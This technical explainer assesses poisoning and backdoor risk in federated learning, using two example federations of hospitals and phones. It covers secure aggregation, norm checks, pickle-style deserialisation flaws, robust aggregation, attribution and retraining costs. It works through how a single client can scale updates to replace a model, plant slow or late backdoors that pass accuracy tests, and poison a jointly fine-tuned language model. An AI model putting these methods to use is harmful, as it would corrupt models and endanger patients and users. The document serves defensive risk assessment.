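The coordinator sees 93, 52 and 68. Each mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel when the numbers are added, and the total is correct. The coordinator can't learn anything about hospital 1's update from 93 alone, because every possible update could have produced it with some combination of masks. A real update has one such number for each parameter, and the hospitals first round their decimals to whole numbers.

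If hospital 3 loses its connection before sending anything, its masks don't cancel. The coordinator adds 93 and 52 and gets 45 instead of the correct 11. To handle this, each hospital gives the others shares of its masking secret in advance, and enough shares together reveal it. The two remaining hospitals supply their shares of hospital 3's secret, and the coordinator computes the leftover masks ($58 + 76 = 134$, which is 34 modulo 100). Subtracting them gives $45 - 34 = 11$.

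This repair creates a risk if hospital 3's message was only late, because the coordinator could then use the recovered masks to turn 68 back into 2. The full protocol therefore has each hospital also add an individual mask. For each hospital, the others help remove either the pairwise masks or the individual mask, but never both.

### Why masking and inspection conflict

Suppose hospital 3 is malicious and sends an update of 30 instead of 2. After masking, the coordinator receives 96 instead of 68. The 96 doesn't look suspicious, because any number from 0 to 99 was equally likely. The total is now 41, which may look high, but the coordinator can't tell which hospital caused the change.

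Secure aggregation protects only the confidentiality of updates (*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, 2026). Its masking also hides each update's length and direction, which an inspector would want to compare.

Researchers often address only one side of this conflict. *FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) keeps the data, the updates and even the model secret during training, but it assumes that clients follow the protocol and leaves poisoning out of scope.

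In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the coordinator sees every update, discards those that point in an unusual direction, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the agreed rule for discarding and combining them. In the paper's tests, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under attack, and producing and checking the proofs took minutes. In Federation A, this would stop the hosting company from secretly counting one hospital twice or leaving another out. But the company would still see all ten updates, so the hospitals would have to trust it with their patients' privacy.

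Lesaignoux and colleagues explain why it is hard to keep updates private while defending against poisoning. Many defences sort the updates or choose the next step based on their contents. Cryptographic methods must hide those choices, so even comparing two numbers is slow. A coordinator could instead inspect the updates inside a TEE, so that its operator sees only the result, but that again means trusting the hardware.

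### Proving the length of a hidden update

A compromise that needs less computation is to check one simple property of each hidden update, such as its length. Norm clipping limits this length, and a client can prove that its update is within the limit without revealing the update.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, combined such proofs with secure aggregation. Each client sends a commitment to every number in its update. In simplified form, the commitment to a value $w$ with a random mask $r$ is $g^w h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside:

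$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}$$

The coordinator can therefore combine the updates without opening any of them. Each client also proves that its committed update $\Delta_k$ satisfies $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2 < B$, where $B$ is the limit. The proof refers to the same commitments that the coordinator adds up, so a client can't prove the bound for one update and submit a different one.

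An attacker could exploit the modular arithmetic to make a large update appear small. The squared length of an update is the sum of its squared entries. In arithmetic modulo 100, an entry of 10 has a square of 100, which becomes 0, so a large update could appear to have zero length. *RoFL* prevents this by also requiring a proof that every entry is small enough to avoid this wraparound.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider choice of checks, since the coordinator can set any public test made up of additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update into shares for the other clients, who jointly check it under the coordinator's supervision. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, one training iteration on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without poisoning. However, every client has to exchange data with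 all the others.

Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, concentrated on reducing this traffic. Their client commits to the whole update with a single value of 256 bits. They compared how much data each client must send, with up to 5% of clients malicious and up to 5% dropping out:

| Method | 100 clients, 10,000 parameters | 1,000 clients, 262,144 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | 705 KB |
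| Earlier secure aggregation, no length check | 45 KB | 1,030 KB |
| *RoFL* | Over 2 MB (estimate) | Over 51 MB |
| *EIFFeL* | 94 MB | 240 GB (estimate) |
| *ACORN*, detection only | 47 KB | 1,032 KB |
| *ACORN*, with removal | 365 KB | 1,350 KB |

The right-hand column matches a round of Federation B, with its 1,000 phones. At that scale, the detection version of *ACORN* adds almost no communication to secure aggregation. Computation is a greater burden, and Bell and colleagues report that it takes up to 80 seconds on a standard laptop for an update with 250,000 entries. That time grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries, so a keyboard model with a million parameters could take over five minutes per round on the laptop, and longer on a phone.

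The detection version discards the whole round if any client cheats, so one malicious phone could stop training by cheating whenever the coordinator selects it. The version with removal drops only the cheating client's update and continues, but it needs more exchanges between the coordinator and the clients, and phones may lose their connection while they wait. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reports 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 clients and reduces this to three, with about 1.6 times as much computation per client. Its privacy guarantee assumes an honest-but-curious coordinator, not a malicious one.

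Other designs are possible with two servers that don't collude. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues) presents a length check for updates split between two servers. Ma and colleagues object that a company rarely has a second server that is independent of the first. The ten hospitals might find this easier, since one of them could run the second server.

A length proof doesn't show that the client trained at all, because random numbers of the right length would pass. It doesn't restrict the update's direction either. Ma and colleagues' guarantee still allows malicious clients to misreport their inputs within the permitted range.

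The damage this allows depends on how often the attacker takes part. Lycklama and colleagues found that a limit on update length stopped attackers who had only one round to plant a backdoor. But a single client that joined every round could slowly teach the model to misclassify rare inputs. The attack's success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds for an unusual way of writing the digit 7, and after 500 rounds for photographs of one airline's planes. Honest clients had few such examples, so their updates did little to correct the error.

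Lycklama and colleagues consider the slow attack a minor concern in most deployments, because an attacker would have to control many phones to be selected so consistently. That reasoning applies to Federation B, but in Federation A every hospital takes part in all 1,000 rounds, so the intruder at the tenth hospital has the access the attack requires.

### When loading an update runs code

An update's numbers arrive in a file or message, which the recipient's software has to turn back into objects in memory. This step is called deserialisation. Some formats can contain instructions for rebuilding those objects, which the software carries out as it loads the file. If an attacker has added a harmful command, it runs on the recipient's computer before anyone can check the numbers.

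The best-known example is pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight common methods of saving models that are vulnerable to this kind of attack, including pickle and the standard save function of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

A malicious update could give a hospital control of the coordinator. A malicious model from the coordinator could reach all ten hospitals in the same round and run on machines that have access to X-rays. Limiting the update's length cannot prevent the resulting harm, which would include stolen records or a disabled hospital network.

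In *A Study on the Security Risks of Model Sharing in Federated Learning*, Di Gennaro, Zanero and Carminati (2026) examined the techniques and tools that federations use to share models. They found that old formats without built-in security are still widely used. They add that public model hubs make the problem worse by letting attackers distribute malicious files on a large scale, and that researchers have found previously unknown flaws even in newer, supposedly safer approaches.

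*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) suggests that users overestimate the security of those safer approaches. In its survey, users trusted settings advertised as secure, despite the weaknesses the paper demonstrates. The paper also cites earlier monitoring of Hugging Face, the largest model hub, that found 91 malicious models in three months.

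Federated-learning frameworks have had such flaws too, including at least two in NVIDIA FLARE in 2022. According to GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022), versions before 2.1.2 used pickle to transfer the credentials of the authority that issues certificates, so the component meant to establish participants' identities could let an attacker run code. OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) records another pickle flaw, in versions before 2.1.4, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker on the network could exploit it without an account.

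Vantage6, another federated-learning framework, used pickle by default until version 4.0.0. OSV's *CVE-2023-23930* (2023) rates the severity of this flaw at only 5.5, partly because an attacker would need a highly privileged account.

The most recent case shows that avoiding pickle isn't enough. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), published in April, describes a flaw in FOBS, FLARE's own message format. In versions before 2.7.2, a specially made message could run code on the recipient's machine. The record lists no known exploitation at the time. The following month, Cybersecurity Help's bulletin *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) listed it with two other flaws, one of which let a remote attacker gain extra privileges through FLARE's dashboard.

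The FOBS flaw scored 8.8, lower than the 2022 score of 9.8, because the attacker needs an account with basic privileges. That requirement is an obstacle in an ordinary company network, but every participant in a federation may already have such an account. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat the lower score as a sign of lower risk.

The most reliable remedy is a format that can hold only numbers and simple labels, such as safetensors. Federations can readily use one because every client already has the model's structure, so an update needs to contain only arrays of a known size. The recipient can reject anything else before loading it. If a model exists only as a pickle file, a restricted loader can help. *PickleBall* (2025) analyses the code of machine-learning libraries to determine what a legitimate model needs, and blocks everything else. In its tests, it loaded most harmless models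 and stopped all known attacks. The program that opens incoming files should also run without access to the X-ray store, in case the loader has an undiscovered flaw.

A safe format doesn't protect clients from a harmful training program, because the coordinator sends them the program to run. GovTech recommends signing software and building production versions through an approved process rather than on an operator's laptop. The hospitals could also require that several hospitals review each new version, as MELLODDY's companies did.

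## How poisoning works and what damage it does

An update can have a safe format and a valid signature, pass a length check and still damage the model. The extent of the damage depends on what the attacker wants, how the coordinator combines updates and how soon anyone notices.

### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can poison either the data or the update. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples that a client trains on but not the training program, as when the intruder relabels collapsed lungs as routine. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update, for example by multiplying every number in it by ten before the hospital's machine signs it.

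Data poisoning affects the shared model through the update computed from the poisoned data. An attacker who can send any update could send that one too, so *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. The distinction still matters when choosing controls, because hardware attestation could reveal that a client multiplied its update before sending it, but not that someone relabelled the X-rays used for training.

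Data poisoning doesn't require a dishonest client. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu et al., 2026) studied organisations that fine-tune a language model together on questions and answers collected from users, some of whom are malicious. A backdoor began to appear when about 2% of each client's examples were poisoned, and it was pronounced at around 10%. In one test with ten honest clients and 10% poisoned examples, the model gave the attacker's answer on 99.8% of the inputs designed to trigger it. A filter designed for central datasets found less than half of the poisoned examples when each client ran it alone. The paper's own method, in which clients share summaries of their examples' gradients, found at least 92%.

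Most defences assume that fewer than half of the clients hold poisoned data. A contractor that labelled X-rays for all ten hospitals in Federation A could break this assumption by mislabelling images, without controlling any hospital.

Attackers also differ in their goals. NIST (2025) classifies them by the security property they violate, which the table below applies to Federation A.

| Goal | Example | Property violated |
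|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning, to make the model worse on all inputs | Random updates make the triage order no better than chance | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning, to cause errors on inputs the attacker selected | The model ranks one particular patient's X-rays as routine | Integrity |
| Backdoor, to cause errors on any input with a chosen property | The model ranks any X-ray with a small white square in the corner as routine | Integrity |

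Untargeted poisoning violates availability in the sense that the model is no longer useful, even though it still responds. An assessor should probably record it under integrity as well, because someone has altered the model without permission. The trigger, which is the property that activates a backdoor, can be an added mark, such as a white square, or something natural, such as the look of images from a portable X-ray machine.

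According to NIST, untargeted poisoning usually shows up in standard metrics such as accuracy, and in federated learning it usually requires the attacker to control a large share of the clients. Targeted poisoning is much harder to defend against.

### How one client can dominate the average

With $n$ equally weighted clients, the averaging rule becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta_k$$

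Suppose client $a$ wants the model to become $w^{*}$. It takes the change it wants, $w^{*} - w_t$, and multiplies it by $n$:

$$\Delta_a = n\,(w^{*} - w_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{t+1} = w^{*} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \neq a}\Delta_k$$

The multiplication cancels the division in the average, so the attacker gets the model it wanted, however far that is from $w_t$, plus whatever the honest clients contributed in that round.

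In Federation A the factor is 10. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 and the intruder wants it to be 0.80. The change is 0.30, so the intruder sends 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 from the tenth hospital. If the other nine hospitals each send 0.01, the new value is 0.50 + (3.0 + 0.09)/10 = 0.809. In Federation B the factor is 1,000, the number of phones in a round.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) calls this model replacement and reports that the backdoor works immediately after a single poisoned round. The attack works better near the end of training, because honest updates are then small and mostly cancel out. A smaller factor also works well, so the attacker doesn't need to know $n$ exactly.

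Scaling isn't always worthwhile. *Curse or Redemption?* multiplied malicious models by 5 and by 10 and found that the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, rose only slightly. The model's general accuracy fell, which would make the attack easier to notice. A coordinator that checks the lengths of updates would also notice one ten times longer than the others. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than an attack spread over several rounds.

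### What norm clipping achieves

Norm clipping removes the advantage of scaling. With a limit $L$, the coordinator replaces each update by

$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k) = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\; \lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2 / L\right)}$$

If $L$ is 1, an update of length 10 shrinks to length 1, while an update of length 0.5 stays as it is. No clipped update is longer than $L$, so after averaging, one attacker can shift the model by at most

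$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{clip}(\Delta_a) \right\rVert_2 \le \frac{L}{n}$$

per round, compared with a client that sends an update of zero. If $f$ attackers take part in each of $T$ rounds, their combined shift is at most $TfL/n$.

One hospital in Federation A can therefore move the model by up to $L/10$ in one round and up to $100L$ over 1,000 rounds. A phone that joins only one round in Federation B can move that federation's model by up to $L/1{,}000$ in total.

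The coordinator could also reject long updates instead of shrinking them. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) points out that the choice makes no difference against an attacker who knows the length limit, since that attacker will always stay within it.

$L$ is difficult to choose because too low a limit slows learning from honest clients, while too high a limit allows larger malicious updates. *FLAME* (2021) notes that updates get smaller as training proceeds, so the limit has to fall with them. A limit that suits round 10 may no longer restrict any client by round 900, when model replacement works best.

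*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) measured how well clipping works on different kinds of data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a clipping limit of 10 reduced a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% without making the model less accurate. On handwritten characters, the success rate was 37% with a limit of 5 and 7% with a limit of 3. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. Adding a little random noise lowered the success rate on handwritten characters from 37% to 16%, but lowered two of the Reddit backdoors only to 57% and 55%. The Reddit result matters most for Federation B, whose model also learns from what people type.

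### Why a small change can do great harm

Clipping limits how far the model's parameters move, but a radiologist cares about how the model ranks X-rays. A small change to the parameters in a well-chosen direction can completely change the ranking of some X-rays without affecting others.

Suppose the triage model were a weighted sum of image features, $s = w \cdot x$, and ranked an X-ray as urgent if $s$ was above zero. One feature, $x_j$, is 0 in every ordinary X-ray and 10 in an X-ray with a white square in the corner, and its weight $w_j$ starts at 0. With $L = 1$, the intruder at the tenth hospital can lower $w_j$ by 0.1 per round.

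After four rounds $w_j$ is −0.4, and a white square lowers the score by 4. An X-ray of a collapsed lung that used to score 3 now scores −1 if it has the square, so it goes to the back of the queue. The model has moved a distance of only 0.4. Every X-ray without a square gets the same score as before, so a test on ordinary X-rays would show nothing wrong.

The other nine hospitals don't correct the error either. The gradient for $w_j$ is a multiple of $x_j$, which is zero in all of their images, so their updates don't change $w_j$. In a real neural network, most parameters affect many inputs, so the attacker's and the other hospitals' updates overlap more. But the example shows why no value of $L$ above zero can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors, since a lower limit only makes the attacker take more rounds.

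### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinator can also replace the average with a robust aggregation rule. Suppose nine honest hospitals send the values 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 for one parameter, and the intruder sends 103. The average of the nine honest values is 3, but the intruder's value raises it to 13.

With ten hospitals, the median is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth values in order, which are both 3.

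A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end removes 1 and 103 and gives 3.25.

Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. The coordinator first assumes a maximum number of attackers, $f$. For each of the $n$ updates, it adds up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates. It then keeps only the update with the smallest total. With ten single-parameter updates and $f = 1$, each total covers the seven nearest values. A value of 3 has a total of 8, while 103 has a total of almost 70,000, so Krum selects 3.

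| Rule | Result in the example | Honest clients needed | Dishonest hospitals tolerated out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13 | All | 0 |
| Median | 3 | More than half | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.25 | More than half, with at least as many values dropped from each end as there are attackers | 4 |
| Krum | 3 | At least three more than the number of attackers | 3 |

Krum needs more honest clients because attackers can send identical updates, which have no distance between them. If $n$ is greater than $2f + 2$, each malicious update has more neighbours than there are other attackers, so at least one of those neighbours must be honest.

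Even when a rule tolerates four attackers, they can still affect the result. If the intruder sends 5 instead of 103, the trimmed mean is still 3.25, because the rule drops one of the two 5s and keeps the other, just as it would drop the 103 and keep the honest 5. The intruder has moved the result by 0.25 without sending anything unusual, and can do the same in the next round.

All three rules work best when honest updates resemble one another. In a federation they often don't, which causes two kinds of trouble.

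Robust aggregation rules, such as the median, can discard honest information. If only one of ten hospitals treats many tuberculosis patients, it may honestly send 20 for a parameter where the other nine send values near 0. The median stays near 0, so the model learns little about tuberculosis. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of fixed thresholds, which can discard useful updates and leave the model less able to handle varied data.

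Differences in clients' data also make an attacker harder to detect. When honest clients split into two groups, the median can give a single client more influence than the average does. Suppose five honest hospitals send −1 and four send +1. If the tenth hospital sends −1, the median is −1, but if it sends +1, the median is 0. The tenth hospital can therefore shift the median by 1 with a value that four honest hospitals also sent. The same choice shifts the average by only 0.2.

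Attackers can exploit this deliberately. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which malicious updates point in a normal direction and stay at a normal distance from honest ones. They also describe attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust. Their defense groups similar updates and uses at least two clients known to be honest as a reference. In Federation A, someone would have to choose these two hospitals. If one of them were the intruder's hospital, the filter would protect the attack by treating that hospital's updates as honest.

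### A medical test of sharing less of the model

A federation can also limit an attacker's reach by sharing less of the model. MELLODDY's companies each kept the final part of their network private, but nobody tested whether that stopped backdoors. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on medical images. Most of the study concerns altered images shown to a finished model, but one experiment tested backdoors.

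The experiments used CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with descriptions. Five clients, each holding mostly images of one class, trained for 50 rounds and made five passes over their own data in each round. CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, stayed fixed. The clients trained only the classification head, which turns those features into an answer. The general threat model gives the attacker one client, which would be 20% of the federation, but the paper doesn't state the attacker's share in the backdoor experiment.

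The table shows attack success rates on three datasets: OrganAMNIST (organs in CT scans), PathMNIST (bowel tissue) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells). Ranges cover three attack settings.

| Method | OrganAMNIST | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, plain averaging | 71% | 99.93% | 100% |
| FedProx, which keeps local models close to the shared one | 41–50% | 51–56% | 100% |
| FedBN, which keeps normalisation layers local | 48–59% | 49–66% | 97–100% |
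| FedPer, which keeps the classification head local | 0% | 9–11% | 100% |

Under plain averaging, the attack also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 84.74% to 18.69% on PathMNIST and from 58.96% to 32.07% on TissueMNIST. A hospital that tested such a model on even a few dozen images would refuse to use it, so the damage looks more like untargeted poisoning than a hidden backdoor.

On TissueMNIST, plain averaging and FedPer both ended with 32.07% accuracy and 100% attack success. Two models that gave every image the attacker's chosen label, with or without the trigger, would produce these numbers. If that happened, 100% overstates how well the models learned the trigger.

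FedPer's 0% on OrganAMNIST needs similar caution. As Fime and colleagues describe the method, the shared encoder was fixed and each client kept its own head, so a poisoned client had no trained parameters to pass on. That would protect the other clients, but it would also remove most of the benefit of federated training. FedPer's accuracy there was 40.84% before any attack, compared with 90.12% for plain averaging.

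For Federation A, the study is good evidence that backdoor training can wreck a medical model under plain averaging, but weaker evidence about how likely a hidden backdoor is. One malicious hospital would also be only one participant in ten, half the share of the study's one client in five.

### Who receives the damage, and why averages hide it

In Federation A, the coordinator sends the new model to all ten hospitals, so a backdoor planted in one round reaches every hospital in the next. In Federation B, a poisoned model first goes to the next 1,000 phones, and then to a million phones when the company releases it.

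These numbers show how many people receive the model, not how many it harms. The expected number of errors is

$$\text{errors} = \text{inputs} \times \text{share with the chosen property} \times \text{attack success rate}$$

Suppose the ten hospitals take 2,000 chest X-rays a day, 1% show a collapsed lung, and the attack makes the model rank half of those as routine. Ten patients a day then wait too long. Suppose also that each phone user types a trigger phrase once a month and the backdoor always works. The keyboard then makes about 33,000 corrupted suggestions a day. Most would be harmless on their own, but *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* gives the example of a backdoor that changes word suggestions about political events.

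Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of harm. If a group makes up a share $s$ of all inputs and the model's accuracy on that group drops by $d$, overall accuracy drops by $s \times d$, provided accuracy on the other inputs stays the same. Suppose the group is 1% of X-rays and accuracy on it falls from 90% to 10%. If accuracy on the other X-rays stays at 90%, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.2%. On a test set of 1,000 X-rays, chance alone typically moves the result by about one percentage point, so this drop would not stand out.

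Reporting accuracy separately for each group helps. The same test set contains about ten X-rays from the affected group, and a fall from nine correct to one is obvious. But the hospitals have to know which groups to check. They would probably think of age, sex and type of machine, but probably not of a white square in the image. If no test image contains the trigger, even a backdoor that works every time leaves every accuracy figure unchanged.

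NIST describes attacks that poison an entire subgroup with little knowledge of the model and a number of examples proportional to the group's size. Small groups therefore take few examples to attack, and they are also hard to monitor. NIST also cites a proof that no general defence can rule out such attacks, so defenders are left with access controls, data checks and records of where examples came from.

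### How long a backdoor lasts

After the attacker leaves, honest clients keep training. Where their training updates the same parameters as the backdoor, each round partly reverses the attacker's changes, and the model gradually loses the hidden behaviour. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Early backdoors often faded this way. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* found that averaging cancelled most of an unscaled attack and that further training quickly erased the rest. NIST reports that most backdoors disappear unless the compromised clients take part regularly, but that they last longer if the attacker places them in the parameters that training uses least. The weight $w_j$ in the white-square example is an extreme case because honest training never changes it.

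Newer backdoor attacks are designed to persist after the malicious clients leave. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested one against a coordinator using FLAME, a defense that combines clustering, clipping and noise. Malicious clients took part for 400 rounds, after which only honest clients continued. Two older backdoors faded gradually, but the new one kept a high success rate.

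*SPA* (2025) reports that a backdoor planted by three malicious clients over 100 rounds kept a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack. The attack ended at round 2,100 and the experiment at round 3,000, so the backdoor may have lasted much longer. However, the coordinator used no defence. *SPA* attributes the durability to the way the backdoor adds to what the model has learned about a class, so that it doesn't conflict with honest updates.

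*STAIN-FL* (2026) studied attacks on surveillance systems. Under plain averaging, continuous attacks reached an average peak success rate of 77.1%, compared with 56.7% for occasional attacks, but the occasional ones were especially hard to detect and remove. After the attackers left, some backdoors settled at a steady success rate instead of falling to zero, and *STAIN-FL* concludes that honest aggregation alone cannot remove them.

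These lifetimes come from research aimed at building durable attacks, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. Even so, an assessor should not assume that a backdoor will fade once the attacker loses access.

A backdoor's durability matters less if the attack comes late. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes attackers who wait until the final stages of training, when honest updates have little effect. If the intruder plants a backdoor in round 990 of 1,000, only ten rounds of honest updates are left to weaken it. The hospitals then stop training and use the model, and the backdoor remains until someone replaces the model.

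### Whether anyone can find the source

An investigation has to establish who acted, what changed and when, with evidence that others can verify. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, explains that a company that trains a model centrally may get this evidence from its training logs and records of where data came from. In a federation, privacy technology hides much of this evidence.

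In Federation A, an investigator who had stored every update could repeat the aggregation for a suspect round with one hospital left out:

$$w_{t+1}^{(-j)} = w_t + \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq j}\Delta_k$$

If the backdoor disappears only when hospital 10's update is left out, the harmful update came from hospital 10. Checking every hospital this way takes ten tests per round, or 10,000 over all of training. It works best for a sudden attack, because a slow attack changes very little in any one round. The investigator also has to know the trigger and see individual updates, which basic secure aggregation hides.

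Even when the hospital is known, the culprit could be a member of its staff, an intruder or a labelling contractor. If the contractor worked for four hospitals, leaving out one of them would barely weaken the backdoor, and the test might not identify any of the four.

NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a wrong prediction back to the training examples that caused it. Only the hospital could run it on its own X-rays, possibly on the machine the intruder controls, though an outside investigator could work from an unaltered copy of the data if the hospital still had one.

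An investigator can't assume that the hosting company's evidence is impartial. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* warns that a dishonest server can change clients' weights, send different models to different clients, or help a client plant a backdoor. Signed updates reduce this problem because a third party can check the signatures and recompute the average. In Federation B, where the coordinator keeps no client identifiers and may see only sums, an investigator might at best find the round in which the damage occurred.

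### What rollback and retraining cost

The simplest repair is to roll the model back and retrain it without the compromised client. The amount of retraining depends mainly on how accurately the investigator can date the attack.

If the intruder started in round 601 and the hospitals find out after round 1,000, they have to repeat 400 rounds. With nine hospitals, that is 3,600 local training runs, or 1.08 million steps at 300 steps per run. If they can't tell when the attack began, they have to repeat all 1,000 rounds, which takes 9,000 runs.

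Rollback is possible only if someone kept the old versions. A model with 25 million parameters takes up about 100 MB at four bytes each, so all 1,000 versions need about 100 GB. Storing them costs much less than retraining, but each version is also a confidential asset. The repaired model loses what it learned from the tenth hospital's genuine patients, at least until the hospital has removed the intruder and checked its labels.

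NIST lists quicker alternatives to full retraining. The coordinator can prune the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor, or fine-tune the model on clean data. However, the hosting company has no clean X-rays of its own, and some backdoors are designed to survive fine-tuning of the last few layers. NIST also cites a result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. The hospitals could therefore show that the white square no longer triggers the backdoor, but not that the intruder left no other trigger.

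Retraining repairs the model but doesn't undo the effects of its past decisions. A radiologist eventually reads every X-ray in the queue, so the harm to patients is delay. If the hospitals used the poisoned model for 30 days on 2,000 X-rays a day, they would have to search 60,000 cases for patients whose treatment came too late. Federation B's company can send a clean keyboard model as soon as it has one, but a phone that stays offline will keep using the poisoned version.

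## How likely poisoning is

A backdoor that delays ten patients a day matters less if nobody is likely to plant one. NIST has assessors estimate how likely an attempt is, then how likely an attempt is to cause harm. In a federation it helps to split the second estimate in two, because an attacker can poison only the rounds that a compromised client joins:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{enough selections} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{attack works} \mid \text{enough selections})$$

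The evidence for the three factors is uneven. Hardly anyone has data on attempts. An assessor who assumes a number of compromised clients can calculate how likely they are to be selected. Researchers have often tested whether attacks work, but usually with far more attackers than a real federation is likely to face.

### Whether anyone tries

Named cases of someone poisoning a deployed federation are hard to find in public sources, though this doesn't show that none has occurred. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, covers healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. According to its abstract, the examples draw on documented incidents, academic research or industry sources, so some may not be attacks that happened. WithSecure's *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*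 describes attacks that the security company built itself, as a demonstration, against an anomaly detector that learns continuously from distributed data.

The lack of known cases is some evidence against frequent attacks that do obvious damage, but much weaker evidence against quiet ones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Its owner has no benchmark and assumes that this is the best the model can do. Even an owner who notices a problem may not recognise an attack, because a malicious update can look the same as one from a faulty device. A company that does recognise an attack may not disclose it.

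The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose 100 federations had each run for three years without a reported attack. If every attack were reported, an assessor could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1% per federation per year (three divided by 300 federation-years). If only one attack in ten were reported, the same record would be compatible with a rate of about 10%.

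Attackers' motives are the other source of evidence. Shejwalkar's group suggests that a company might sabotage a competitor's model, since even a small loss of accuracy affects most of the competitor's users. But they doubt that many criminals would try. Someone who controls a large number of phones can steal passwords, commit advertising fraud or demand ransoms, all of which pay better than making a keyboard's predictions less accurate. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. An insider at the app's maker could reach many phones more easily, but would probably also control the coordinator and so have no need to poison updates.

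This reasoning makes an attempt on Federation B look unlikely, but it doesn't give a probability. It applies poorly to Federation A, where an intruder may already be inside a hospital's network for another reason, such as extortion.

### How often the coordinator selects an attacker

In Federation B, the coordinator picks 1,000 of the million phones in each round, so any one phone has a chance of $C = 0.001$. If an attacker controls $m$ phones, the chance that at least one of them takes part in $T$ rounds is

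$$1 - (1 - C)^{mT}$$

The formula treats selections as independent, which is accurate enough at this scale.

| Compromised phones | At least one in a given round | At least one in 100 rounds | At least one in the last ten rounds | Average selections over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.995% | 63% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 1,000 |

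An attacker with 100 phones takes part in about one round in ten, but is almost certain to take part in at least one of the first hundred. The same attacker has a 63% chance of taking part in at least one of the last ten rounds, when a backdoor has the least time to fade.

An attacker who gets phones into a training round may not get in enough of them to poison the model. An attacker with 1,000 phones has an average of one in each round, alongside 999 honest ones. Five or more of the attacker's phones are in the same round about 0.4% of the time, and five is only 0.5% of the participants. The attacker would need 100,000 phones to make up 10% of an average round.

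Under norm clipping with a limit of $L$, a phone can move the model by at most $L/1{,}000$ each time it is selected. Over 1,000 rounds, 100 phones can move it by about $0.1L$ in total and 1,000 phones by about $L$, compared with $100L$ for one hospital in Federation A.

These figures assume that every phone is equally likely to be selected. If an attacker tripled each of their phones' chances of selection by keeping it idle, charging and on wi-fi, at least one of 100 such phones would be selected in 26% of rounds instead of 9.5%.

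### The case that researchers overstated the risk

*Back to the Drawing Board* made the first strong case that research had exaggerated the danger of poisoning. Earlier attack papers typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20% or more of the clients in a federation of 50 to 100. For an app with a billion installations, such as Google's Gboard keyboard, an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the clients.

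Shejwalkar and colleagues classified attackers by what they can change, what they know about the shared model, and whether they attack once or keep adapting. This gives eight combinations, of which they consider two realistic:

- A data poisoner can't see the model and corrupts the clients' data once, before training starts. This attacker might reach up to 0.1% of clients.
- A model poisoner breaks into the devices, sees the model whenever the coordinator selects one of them, and adjusts the malicious updates as training proceeds. Because breaking in is harder, this attacker might reach up to 0.01%.

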